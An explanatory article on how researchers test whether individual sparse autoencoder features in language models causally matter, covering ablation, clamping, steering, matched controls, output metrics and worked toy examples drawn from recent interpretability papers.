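# Measuring the causal relevance of individual learned dictionary features

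## What is a learned dictionary feature, and what would it mean for one to matter?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few patterns from a very long learned list, called a dictionary. Each pattern in the dictionary is a feature. Many features seem to stand for something. For example, one is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on discussions of neuroscience. It is harder to tell whether the language model uses such a feature to produce its output.

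### From text to logits

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It first turns each token in the text into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream carries each layer's output to later layers but does no computation itself. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

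The activation vector, written x below, is the content of the stream at one layer and one token. (Researchers also train SAEs on other internal vectors, such as the neuron activations inside a layer.) The Bau Lab's account of the residual stream explains that, after the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix. This produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, so a token becomes more likely if its logit rises while the others stay the same.

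### The sparse autoencoder

The individual entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, and a single concept can spread over many neurons. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) start from the same difficulty in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed looking for directions instead, chosen so that a few of them add up to each activation vector. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) did the same for a layer of 512 neurons and argued that these directions, which are combinations of neurons, are better units of analysis than individual neurons.

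An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative values (and in some versions small positive ones) to zero. The vector z has one entry per feature. Entry z_j is the feature activation of feature j, and it is zero on most tokens. Column j of W_dec is the decoder direction d_j. When feature j is active, it adds d_j, scaled by z_j, to the rebuilt activation.

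The rebuilt vector x̂ almost never equals x. The difference, e = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and with it the accounts balance exactly:

x = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + e.

The error is not always small. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That leaves up to 35% of the variance in e, which no feature describes but the model's later layers can still use.

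### Where the labels come from

Features have no names when training ends. To name one, researchers collect the texts on which z_j is largest and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the 20 most strongly activating texts for each feature, and had another language model rate how well about a thousand activating examples fitted the proposed description. Others automate the whole procedure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes the resulting auto-interpretability scores as measures of the agreement between an explanation and a pattern of activations.

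A good label predicts when the feature is active, but the calculation doesn't use the language model's output. Templeton and colleagues distinguished two claims they set out to establish for each feature: "specificity", meaning that the concept is present when the feature is active, and "influence on behavior", meaning that changing the activation changes what the model does. Even strong evidence for specificity doesn't show whether the feature influences behavior.

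### Why training gives no guarantee

One might hope that the SAE would learn only patterns that the network uses. Nothing in its training ensures this. If every decoder direction has length 1, a typical training objective is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + …),

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises having much activation in z, and λ sets the balance. A mistake along a direction that all later layers ignore costs as much as an equally large mistake along the direction on which the answer hangs. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, conclude that there is only indirect reason to think the learned directions matter to the network. They point to an extreme case: a large enough dictionary could give every single data point its own feature, which would reconstruct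 the data very well and reveal nothing about the computation. Their remedy is to train the SAE to preserve the model's output probabilities instead. They grant that this carries its own risk, since the altered activations might reach the same output by a different route through the network.

The Apollo Research post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes "features of the activations", which help describe the statistics of the activation vectors, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. One of its examples is a layer of ten neurons whose only function is to approximate the square of an input number. The next step of the network uses only the direction in this ten-dimensional space that yields the square, and the other nine directions are by-products. An SAE trained only on the activations of these ten neurons cannot identify which direction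 the network uses.

In another of the post's examples, the inputs are coloured shapes, and later layers handle colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will still learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because one active feature per object is sparser than two. These labels would be accurate, but none would name a variable that the network uses.

Elhage and colleagues expect space in the residual stream to be in high demand, so the model plausibly uses a pattern that takes up some of it. But they also note that information stays in the stream until some layer removes it, so a pattern may be left over from a computation that finished several layers earlier. The demand for space is therefore a reason to expect that many features matter, but it is poor evidence about any particular one.

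Suppose a feature is active whenever a text uses British spelling, and its label says so correctly. It is active on "My favourite colour is blue. Two plus two equals", but the model's next token, "four", does not depend on it. The model would also continue with "four" if the text said "favorite color". If the text instead ended in "I would like to apolog", the same feature might determine whether the model continues with "ise" or "ize".

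### The general form of an effect

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature and compare outputs. Let h stand for the activation vectors at all the tokens of an input, at the layer where the SAE sits. Let F(h) be the output metric, a single number that comes from running the rest of the network on h, for instance the logit of "four" minus the logit of "five". The effect of an intervention on one input is then

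D = F(h + edit) − F(h),

and researchers usually report its average over many inputs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use this form for several interventions that differ only in the edit. Removing a feature (ablation) subtracts z_j d_j at each token. Amplifying it (steering) adds some multiple of d_j.

A toy example shows how a feature can accurately track a property of the text and still have no effect on the output. Take an activation vector with two entries, (3, 1), and an output metric F equal to twice the first entry, so that F = 6. Feature A has direction (1, 0) and activation 3. Feature B has direction (0, 1) and activation 1. Removing A reduces F to 0, so the change D is −6. Removing B gives D = 0, no matter how accurately B tracks a property of the text. In a real network, F is the result of a long chain of nonlinear steps,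 and researchers can't determine D by inspecting the formula, so they have to run the model twice, once with the feature and once without it.

Guo and colleagues add the edit to the original activation, which preserves the reconstruction error e. Arad and colleagues change the feature's activation, decode the whole of z and run the rest of the model on the result, which drops e. Compared with the untouched model, the activation has then changed by the intended edit minus e, so D mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of losing what the SAE failed to reconstruct. A fairer baseline for this method is the model running on the unedited reconstruction.

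### What a claim of relevance has to name

The claim "this feature matters" can't be checked until we specify several details, and the choice of each can change the answer.

Ablation can set a feature's activation z_j to zero or to a reference value r, such as the feature's average activation. With a reference value, the edit is (r − z_j) d_j. If the British-spelling feature has activation 2 on some text and its average is also 2, setting it to zero removes 2 d_j and setting it to the average removes nothing, so the two experiments can give completely different results for the same feature on the same text.

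The choice of token positions matters as much. The British-spelling feature may be active on "favourite" and "colour" but inactive at the final token. Removing it only at the final token then changes nothing, because its activation there is already zero, but removing it at every token might have an effect. Guo and colleagues edit all positions after the first for their ablations but only the final position for steering, so the two sets of results don't measure the same thing.

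A feature's measured effect also depends on the inputs it is averaged over. The British-spelling feature would have a different average effect on arithmetic problems than on letters to the bank. Effects can also cancel out in an average, so a feature that raises the metric by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. A test of whether a feature does anything at all should therefore also include the average absolute effect.

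The output metric comes last in the formula and is perhaps the easiest part to forget. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics model, tests causal relevance only relative to one downstream head, an output stage attached to the network. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, argues more generally that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, similarly ask researchers, in statistical terms, to state the exact quantity they want to estimate and the class of interventions that defines it.

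With the slots filled, the claim about the invented feature is specific enough that someone could show it to be false. For example, the claim might be that setting the feature to zero at every token lowers the logit of "ise" relative to "ize" by 1.5 on average across letters written in British English.

### Correlation, contribution, necessity, sufficiency

Even careful writers slide between four different claims about a feature and a behaviour.

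The weakest sense in which a feature can matter is correlation: across many inputs, the feature tends to be active when the behaviour occurs. Suppose the British-spelled texts in a collection happen to ask about London more often than the others. The spelling feature will then predict the answer "London" even if it has no part in producing it. More data of the same kind need not help, and Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. For example, suppose some component c of the activation equals 1 on every natural input, and compare two networks with outputs F and F + 5(c − 1). The added term is zero on natural inputs, so both networks produce the same outputs and the same correlations. If c is set to 0, however, the effects of this edit differ by 5 between the networks. No statistic computed from natural activations and outputs can distinguish the two networks when the edit moves the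 activation in a direction that never varies on natural inputs. Someone with access to the actual network can make the edit and measure its effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) likewise treats even a perfect match between a feature's direction and a known concept as a correlational claim, which only an intervention can get beyond.

A feature's contribution is how much its activity raised or lowered the output metric on a single input. Suppose the logit of "four" is 9 and the logit of "five" is 4, and removing a feature lowers the logit of "four" to 8 without changing the other. Measured by this removal, the feature contributed 1 to the difference between the logits, though the model still answers "four" without it. Joshi and colleagues classify questions about a particular input as counterfactual, the highest level in a hierarchy that starts with associations and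 then interventions. They warn that an answer for one run of the model does not by itself carry over to other inputs.

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the feature is removed. The feature in the last example contributed without being necessary. Zhao points out that another feature might compensate on a different distribution, so a finding of necessity applies only to the inputs tested. A feature can also be necessary without correlating with the behaviour. If its activation is the same on every input, it correlates with nothing, but removing it could still wreck the output.

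A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise have occurred. Zhao cautions that such an edit may bypass the upstream computation that normally activates the feature. A direction can therefore be sufficient when a researcher adds it by hand and still play no part in how the model ordinarily produces that behaviour.

All of these are claims about a direction in the model's activations, and the label is a further hypothesis. Zhao notes that, without extra assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two properties that always occur together in the training data. Removing the "British spelling" feature might turn "ise" into "ize" because the feature represents spelling, or because it represents something about the writer's nationality that correlates with spelling in the data. D would be the same in both cases.

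## What does removing a feature show?

The most direct test of whether a model uses a feature is to remove the feature and see how the output changes. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting the result.

### One ablation, step by step

To remove feature j at one layer of a language model, a researcher runs the model on a text up to that layer and collects the activation vector x at every token. The SAE's encoder turns each x into a list of feature activations z. She sets z_j to zero, leaves the other entries alone and passes the list through the decoder, which gives an ablated reconstruction. She then adds back the reconstruction error e, which is x minus the unedited reconstruction. She replaces the original vectors with the results, runs the remaining layers and measures the output metric. The effect of the removal is this value minus the value from the unedited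 model. If the model is generating text, she repeats the edit at every new token.

The ablated reconstruction lacks only the term z_j d_j, so adding the error back gives x − z_j d_j. Researchers can therefore skip the decoder and subtract z_j d_j from x directly.

For example, the toy features A and B contribute (3, 0) and (0, 1) to the reconstruction. If the reconstruction error is (0.2, 0.1), the original activation is (3.2, 1.1). Removing A and adding back the error gives (0.2, 1.1). The output metric, still twice the first entry, falls from 6.4 to 0.4, so the effect of removing A is −6.

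Researchers can also leave the error out, as long as they leave it out of both runs. They then compare the model running on (3, 1) with the model running on (0, 1). The metric falls from 6 to 0, again an effect of −6. The two methods agree here only because the metric is linear. If it were the square of the first entry, the effect would be −10.2 with the error and −9 without it. Real networks are nonlinear, so the methods can disagree. An advantage of keeping the error is that the comparison starts from an activation the model actually produced.

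Comparing an ablated reconstruction with the original activation gives wrong answers. Removing B this way leaves (3, 0), so the metric (twice the first entry again) is 6, against 6.4 for the untouched model. B appears to have an effect of −0.4, although the metric does not depend on it. Any other feature that is inactive on this text, or that does not affect the metric, would show the same −0.4, because the difference comes from dropping the reconstruction error. The effect of A would be measured as −6.4 instead of −6. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting the prediction loss of the untouched model and of the model running on reconstructions as separate conditions.

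Even with the error added back, an ablation can only remove what the SAE has captured. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that no edit to a feature can change the error, so the quality of the reconstruction limits what the analysis can establish. Part of a feature's pattern may be in the error, because the usual training objective penalizes activation and so pushes activations below their best-fitting values. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal measured this in a toy network by keeping the same features active and refitting only their strengths, which rose by 22.5% on average. If a feature has activation 1 where 1.225 would fit best, setting it to zero removes about 82% of the pattern and leaves the rest in the error.

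### What replaces the activation

Zero is only one possible replacement. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), which ablated parts of image classifiers, gives the general requirement that the new value should not depend on the input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines several ways to meet it for whole components of a network, and the definitions carry over to features:

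- Zero ablation sets z_j to 0 at every token.
- Mean ablation sets z_j to its average over a chosen set of texts, with a separate average for each position in the text.
- Resample ablation sets z_j to the value it has on another text, which the researcher draws at random.

The table shows the edits, as multiples of d_j, for a feature whose activations at the same position in four texts are 0, 0, 2 and 6.

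| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Edit, zero ablation | 0 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Edit, mean ablation (mean 2) | +2 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| Edit, resample ablation (draws 2, 6, 0, 0) | +2 | +6 | −2 | −6 |

Mean ablation turns the feature on in the first two texts, where it was inactive. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen texts and preserve what is constant. The choice of texts therefore changes what the ablation tests. If all the texts are in British English, mean ablation keeps a British-spelling feature at its typical level and tests only the variation around that level.

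The choice of replacement value matters less for a rare feature and a broad set of texts. A feature with activation 4 on one token in 500, and zero elsewhere, has a mean of 0.008. Where it is active, mean ablation subtracts 3.992 d_j and zero ablation subtracts 4 d_j. An activation drawn at random from the same texts would almost always be zero too.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* also repeats an older objection that zero is an arbitrary value for a component. The objection is weaker for an SAE feature, which is usually zero. A separate problem is that zeroing a feature can leave the activation vector as a whole in a state that the model never produces.

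### One removal, several metrics

Suppose a feature's only effect is to add 1.5 to the logit of the right token, and only one other token is a serious rival. The probability of the right token is then 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is its logit minus the rival's. The table shows the effect of removing the feature on one prompt with a margin of 1 and another with a margin of 5.

| Output metric | Margin of 1 | Margin of 5 |
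|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 → −0.5 | 5 → 3.5 |
| Probability of the right token | 0.73 → 0.38 | 0.993 → 0.971 |
| Log-probability of the right token | −0.31 → −0.97 | −0.007 → −0.030 |
| Is the answer right? | yes → no | yes → yes |

The feature contributes exactly the same amount in both cases, and removing it changes the logit difference equally. The probability, however, falls by 0.35 in the first case and only 0.02 in the second, while accuracy falls to zero in the first and doesn't change in the second. The logit difference is therefore the better measure of how much the feature contributes. To test whether the model's behaviour depends on the feature, the relevant measure is whether the answer flips, though that also depends on how much support the answer has from elsewhere.

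A single logit is a weaker measure than the difference between two, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The logit of "four" can therefore fall without "four" becoming any less likely. The average loss over ordinary text can hide a real effect. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000 and removing it raises the loss there by 0.5, the average rises by only 0.0005, ignoring any effect on later tokens. Measuring the effect where the feature is active is usually more informative.

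The metric also determines which ability the experiment tests. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, suppressed features specific to one language in Google's model Gemma 3, then tested whether the model could still produce, understand and translate that language. Suppressing a single French feature stopped the model from producing French but left intact its comprehension of French and its performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If the researchers had scored only the French output, they might have concluded that they had removed the model's knowledge of French. They conclude instead that such edits change the model's tendency to produce certain outputs without removing the underlying knowledge.

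That conclusion is plausible, but it goes somewhat beyond what the ablation shows. Production depended on this feature, and comprehension, as tested, did not. Comprehension could still depend on other French features that the researchers left in place.

### Is the effect specific?

Removing a feature can reduce a behaviour just by damaging the model in general. To check for this, researchers also measure outputs that the feature should not affect. Bal defines ablation specificity as the drop in the target output divided by the average absolute change in the other outputs. If the target falls by 0.8 and the others change by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 160. A value near 1 means that the target fell by about as much as the other outputs changed on average.

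A ratio doesn't show the size of the effect, since a drop of 0.0008 with side effects of 0.000005 would also give a ratio of 160. The ratio also depends on which other outputs the researcher includes.

Bal applied the measure in a setting where he knew the right answers. His toy network compresses 32 input numbers into 8 and then rebuilds them, and it learns to represent 22 of the 32 well. The network's weights reveal the true direction for each input. He trained two SAEs on the 8-number activations, each with 128 features. One allows 4 active features at a time and works well, and the other allows 13 and is deliberately poor. For each true direction, he found the closest decoder direction and counted it as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical. Bal ignored the sign, so exactly opposite directions also score 1.)

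| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| True directions with a match | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched features never active when their input is present | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |

These figures come from a rerun in which Bal fixed every source of randomness. Most of the matched features had strong and specific effects, though a few had none. The 77% reported for the poor SAE in the paper's abstract is much more dramatic, but it comes from an earlier run. It represents 17 of 22 closest directions, and the text identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold.

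This evidence comes from one toy network, with only one training run per SAE in the rerun. Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5, but only 7 concepts had a match. The median specificity was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so the typical feature barely did better than general damage. Seven features from a single layer are too few to support further conclusions.

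In larger models, researchers often check specificity by testing the model on unrelated tasks. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) removed a direction associated with translation (a function vector, not an SAE feature). The correct translation fell substantially in the model's ranking of next tokens, while accuracy on other tasks changed by at most 1 to 2 points. This is encouraging, but ranking is a more sensitive metric than accuracy, which can stay the same even when the logits move a lot, as the example with a margin of 5 shows. Using ranks or logit differences for all the tasks would be a fairer test.

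A large effect on the right task can also mislead. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) searched for translation features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and tested those it found in all four search settings. It measured the effects with chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. Removing one feature lowered the score by between 8 and 15 points. But amplifying it also lowered the score in every setting, by up to 1.8 points, which one would not expect if the feature turned translation on. The model may well need this feature to translate, but that does not make it a translation feature. Only one feature in each model consistently improved translation when amplified and worsened it when removed.

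### Matched random controls

Removing almost anything from a network changes the output a little. To judge whether a feature's effect is large enough to be interesting, researchers compare it with the effects of removing randomly chosen features from the same SAE.

The random features should resemble the tested one in firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a feature is active, and in activation strength. Frequency matters because zeroing a feature active on one token in ten edits a thousand times more tokens than zeroing one active on one in 10,000. Strength matters because the edit z_j d_j is longer when the activation is larger. A researcher might pick 100 features whose frequency and average activation are both within a factor of two of the tested feature's, and remove each of them on the same texts. If 3 of the 100 have an effect at least as large as the tested feature's, a standard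 calculation gives a p-value of (3 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.04.

Removing a strong feature can change a model's output less than removing a weaker one. Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish", with a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by how well their activations tracked the answers on such prompts. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, even though the edit was four times as long as the one for the 23rd. Removing the 23rd, which had been suppressing the right answer, raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it does not show how often this happens.

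### Features for a single word

The largest of these ablation studies uses features with unusually simple labels. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from six language models and three families of SAEs for single-token features, which are active on one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". To choose features for ablation, they compared decoder directions with token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and kept features whose direction aligned much more closely with one token's embedding than with any other.

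They then ran the models on 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens, subtracted z_j d_j wherever feature j was active, and measured the logit of the feature's own token at those positions. The controls were random features from the same SAE that were not single-token features and whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. In 178 of 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing controls, after correcting for the number of tests.

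This is strong evidence of a difference between the two groups, but the typical effect is small. In six of the seven combinations of model and SAE that cover these layers, the median change in the token's logit was between −0.002 and −0.027. If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.002 lowers the odds of the token by about 0.2%. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the median change of −0.37 lowers the odds by about 31%. The effect also varied with the kind of word. Removal moved the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of the features for numbers, but for only 13% of the features for content nouns, which made up about half the sample.

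A model's logits at one token are scores for the next token. When the "Manhattan" feature is active on the word "Manhattan", the metric therefore measures the model's score for a second "Manhattan", which is rarely the right continuation. A fall in this logit shows that the feature affects the output, but not that the model needs the feature to predict the text correctly.

The choice of controls may also make the single-token features look more important than they are. Cho and colleagues matched the controls on strength but not on firing frequency, and measured them at the positions where the single-token feature was active. A random sparse feature is probably inactive at many of those positions, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. The median effects of the controls were indeed close to zero, between 0 and −0.0012.

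Cho and colleagues did test another possible explanation. They had selected features for their resemblance to a token's embedding, and removing any such direction might lower that token's logit. They therefore compared these single-token features with the most similarly aligned features that were not single-token features. The single-token features had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the average change was −0.475 for single-token features and −0.035 for the controls. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, however, the averages were −1.91 and −1.32, so the controls had about two thirds of the effect even though they were much less closely aligned with the embedding. This suggests that alignment accounts for a good part of the result in that layer.

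An ablation result also depends on the SAE. Cho and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with a feature for "al", as in "et al." Removing the feature lowered the logit of "al" by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with the other. Since the language model was the same, neither number alone measures how important the word is to the model.

### When nothing changes

If removing a feature has no effect, the researcher should first check that the feature was active. All five inactive matches in Bal's rerun have the same explanation. The toy network represents some pairs of inputs as opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE learns a single feature for the axis. Feature activations can't be negative, so the feature is active for only one of the two inputs. Its decoder direction, with the sign reversed, matches the other input almost perfectly, with a cosine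 of 0.9997 in one case. But the feature is never active when that input appears alone, so removing it changes nothing. This zero effect results from the encoder and isn't evidence about whether the network uses the direction.

Even if the feature was active, removing it could show no effect because the metric is insensitive or there are too few texts. One way to check is to run the same experiment on a feature already known to matter. If removing that feature shows no effect either, the experiment could not have detected one.

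A researcher can then report the range of effects consistent with the data. For example, she might find that removing the British-spelling feature changes the logit difference between "ise" and "ize" by an average of between −0.02 and +0.03 across 2,000 letters. This would rule out a large average effect of that edit on letters like these. It would not show that the model doesn't use information about British spelling, because another feature may carry the same information or compensate when the first is removed. Similarly, the unchanged comprehension scores in the French study are a null result for one feature, not for everything the model represents about French.

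## What does clamping or amplifying a feature show?

Ablation can only test a feature on inputs where it is active. To see what the feature could do on other inputs, researchers turn it on artificially, often far above its usual level, and look at how the output changes.

### Two ways to turn a feature up

Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value c, so the edit at each token is (c − z_j) d_j. Steering adds a fixed multiple s of the decoder direction, so the edit is s d_j for every input. The table shows both edits, as multiples of d_j, for a feature whose activations in four texts are 0, 0, 2 and 6.

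| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Edit, clamping at 4 | +4 | +4 | +2 | −2 |
| Edit, clamping at 60 | +60 | +60 | +58 | +54 |
| Edit, steering with s = 4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

Clamping at 4 turns the feature up in three texts and down in the fourth, so an average over the four would mix two opposite interventions. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose steering to avoid this. Clamping at 60 also avoids it, because every edit is large and positive. But clamping at any value gives the feature the same activation in all four texts, which erases any information its variation carried, while steering preserves the differences.

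Zero ablation is clamping with c = 0. Subtracting a fixed multiple of d_j, which researchers often call suppression, is a different operation. With s = −4, text 1 receives −4 d_j even though the feature was inactive. The terminology is confusing because Templeton and colleagues and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) both call clamping "feature steering".

### A different question from ablation

Amplifying a feature tests whether its direction can produce an effect, including on texts where the feature was inactive, whereas ablation tests whether an active feature contributed to the output.

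Suppose a researcher amplifies the British-spelling feature on a letter written in American English, and the model continues "I would like to apolog" with "ise". This shows that amplifying the feature is sufficient to change the spelling, but not that the model normally uses the feature. Amplification can also have little effect when the model does rely on the feature. If the model already writes "ise" in 99% of British letters, amplification can hardly raise the rate, even if removing the feature would lower it to 20%.

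### How strong should the edit be?

Templeton and colleagues express a clamped value as a multiple of the feature's highest activation over the SAE's training data. If that maximum is 8, clamping at 5× means setting the activation to 40. They usually had to clamp outside the observed range to get interesting results, and typically tried values between −10× and 10×. Around 100×, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect large values are needed because a concept normally activates several related features together, while the experiment amplifies only one.

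Steering strength can also be measured against the length of the activation vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, at the layers where they steered. Adding a vector of length 10 therefore means adding more than a quarter of the average activation length in the Llama model, but less than 1% of it in the Qwen model. Strengths from different papers cannot be compared without knowing these lengths.

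Features in the same model also differ in how strongly they must be amplified to produce the same effect. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a feature whose decoder direction has many close neighbours in the dictionary reaches a set threshold of refusals at a much smaller coefficient than an isolated one. Amplifying such a feature also partly pushes along its neighbours' directions, so a small required coefficient may reflect their effects more than the importance of the feature itself.

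*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes steering strength as still chosen largely by heuristics. It suggests finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for instance before almost all the probability falls on a few tokens, and searching only below that strength. Its theory covers steering vectors made by subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on another, and it leaves SAE features to future work.

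### The early clamping experiments

In the best-known demonstrations, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet to multiples of their maximum activation. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10× its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to 5× its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

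Their tests of a feature for errors in computer code were more informative, because they both raised and lowered the feature's activation. When they clamped the feature high, the model predicted an error message for correct code. Clamping it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. If the prompt ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model also rewrote the code correctly, although this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt. They also clamped a feature for addition on code that did not add anything, and the model responded as if it did.

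These results are good evidence for the labels. The researchers derived each label from texts where the feature was active, and the predicted effects then appeared in texts where the feature was inactive. A direction with no role in the model's computations would be unlikely to produce such specific errors. But the researchers chose features that were easy to interpret and presented individual examples without success rates or random controls.

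They also took seven cases where steering with a feature had worked and tried steering with vectors built from a few example texts instead. The vectors worked about as well in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. Because the comparison included only cases where the feature had worked, it probably overstates the advantage of features over vectors.

### Scoring behaviour and coherence together

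A dose-response curve plots behaviour against the strength of the edit. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven ways of asking questions. For all seven, the match with the intended kind of question rose with the steering coefficient, and for four it exceeded 0.9 out of 1. The score for fluency and format fell at high coefficients, so the plots connect points only where that score is above 4.0. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which compared feature steering with prompting, also found that keeping the text coherent was a major difficulty.

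If a study scores only the behaviour, incoherent answers can distort the result in either direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature labelled "metaphysical questions" and counted answers containing philosophical words. The rate was 48.6% without steering, 51.4% at a coefficient of +500 and 1.4% at +1000. At +1000, 88.9% of the answers were loops or jumbled words, so the drop is not good evidence that strong steering reverses the feature's effect. Results for a feature labelled "humans creating art" were more trustworthy, with few broken answers. The corresponding rate rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500.

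In other cases, broken output can look like success. With three features amplified together, 89% of the answers to practical requests, such as one for a soup recipe, contained philosophical words. But all of these answers contained recycled phrases, and their vocabulary was about a third as varied as normal. The intervention added philosophical words without making the model write a philosophical recipe.

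The usual automatic checks look for very short answers, a word repeated several times in a row or a long run of one character, and they flagged none of these answers. Another common check measures how much probability the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. It tended to favour the wrong outputs, because recycled phrases are easier to predict than a real change of voice. Measuring the variety of vocabulary worked better, though Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen have not yet calibrated it against human ratings.

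### The steering grid

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering that feature alone at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as one cell in a grid. The columns are steering coefficients, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The rows are a single feature, several features together, and random directions that distort the activation vectors to the same degree.

They asked three small chat models open-ended questions, such as what fascinates them, and practical questions about cooking and cars. Each model repeatedly used a narrow vocabulary in its open-ended answers, which in Qwen3-1.7B came from the philosophy of mind. They ranked features by how much more active each was in the open-ended answers than in the practical ones, then steered some of the highest-ranked features by adding a multiple of the feature's unit-length decoder direction at every token.

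One of these features was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because its strongest examples often began with statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". The table shows the results of steering this feature while the model answered eight questions about its identity, with 96 answers for each coefficient. An answer counts as intact if it repeats no sequence of five words and its vocabulary is varied enough.

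| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Flagged by the usual checks | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Variety of vocabulary, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Turning a disclaimer feature up to +500 removed the model's disclaimers, contrary to what the feature's label suggests. The model instead adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, with lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature only at its ordinary strength and that the same direction has a different effect at higher strengths.

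The evidence for a second voice is weaker than the quotation suggests, since only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact. The original label may also have been poor. When the researchers gave the feature's strongest unsteered examples to two new AI labellers, both described introspective self-reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. If the feature does represent introspection, it is much less surprising that amplifying it makes the model more introspective.

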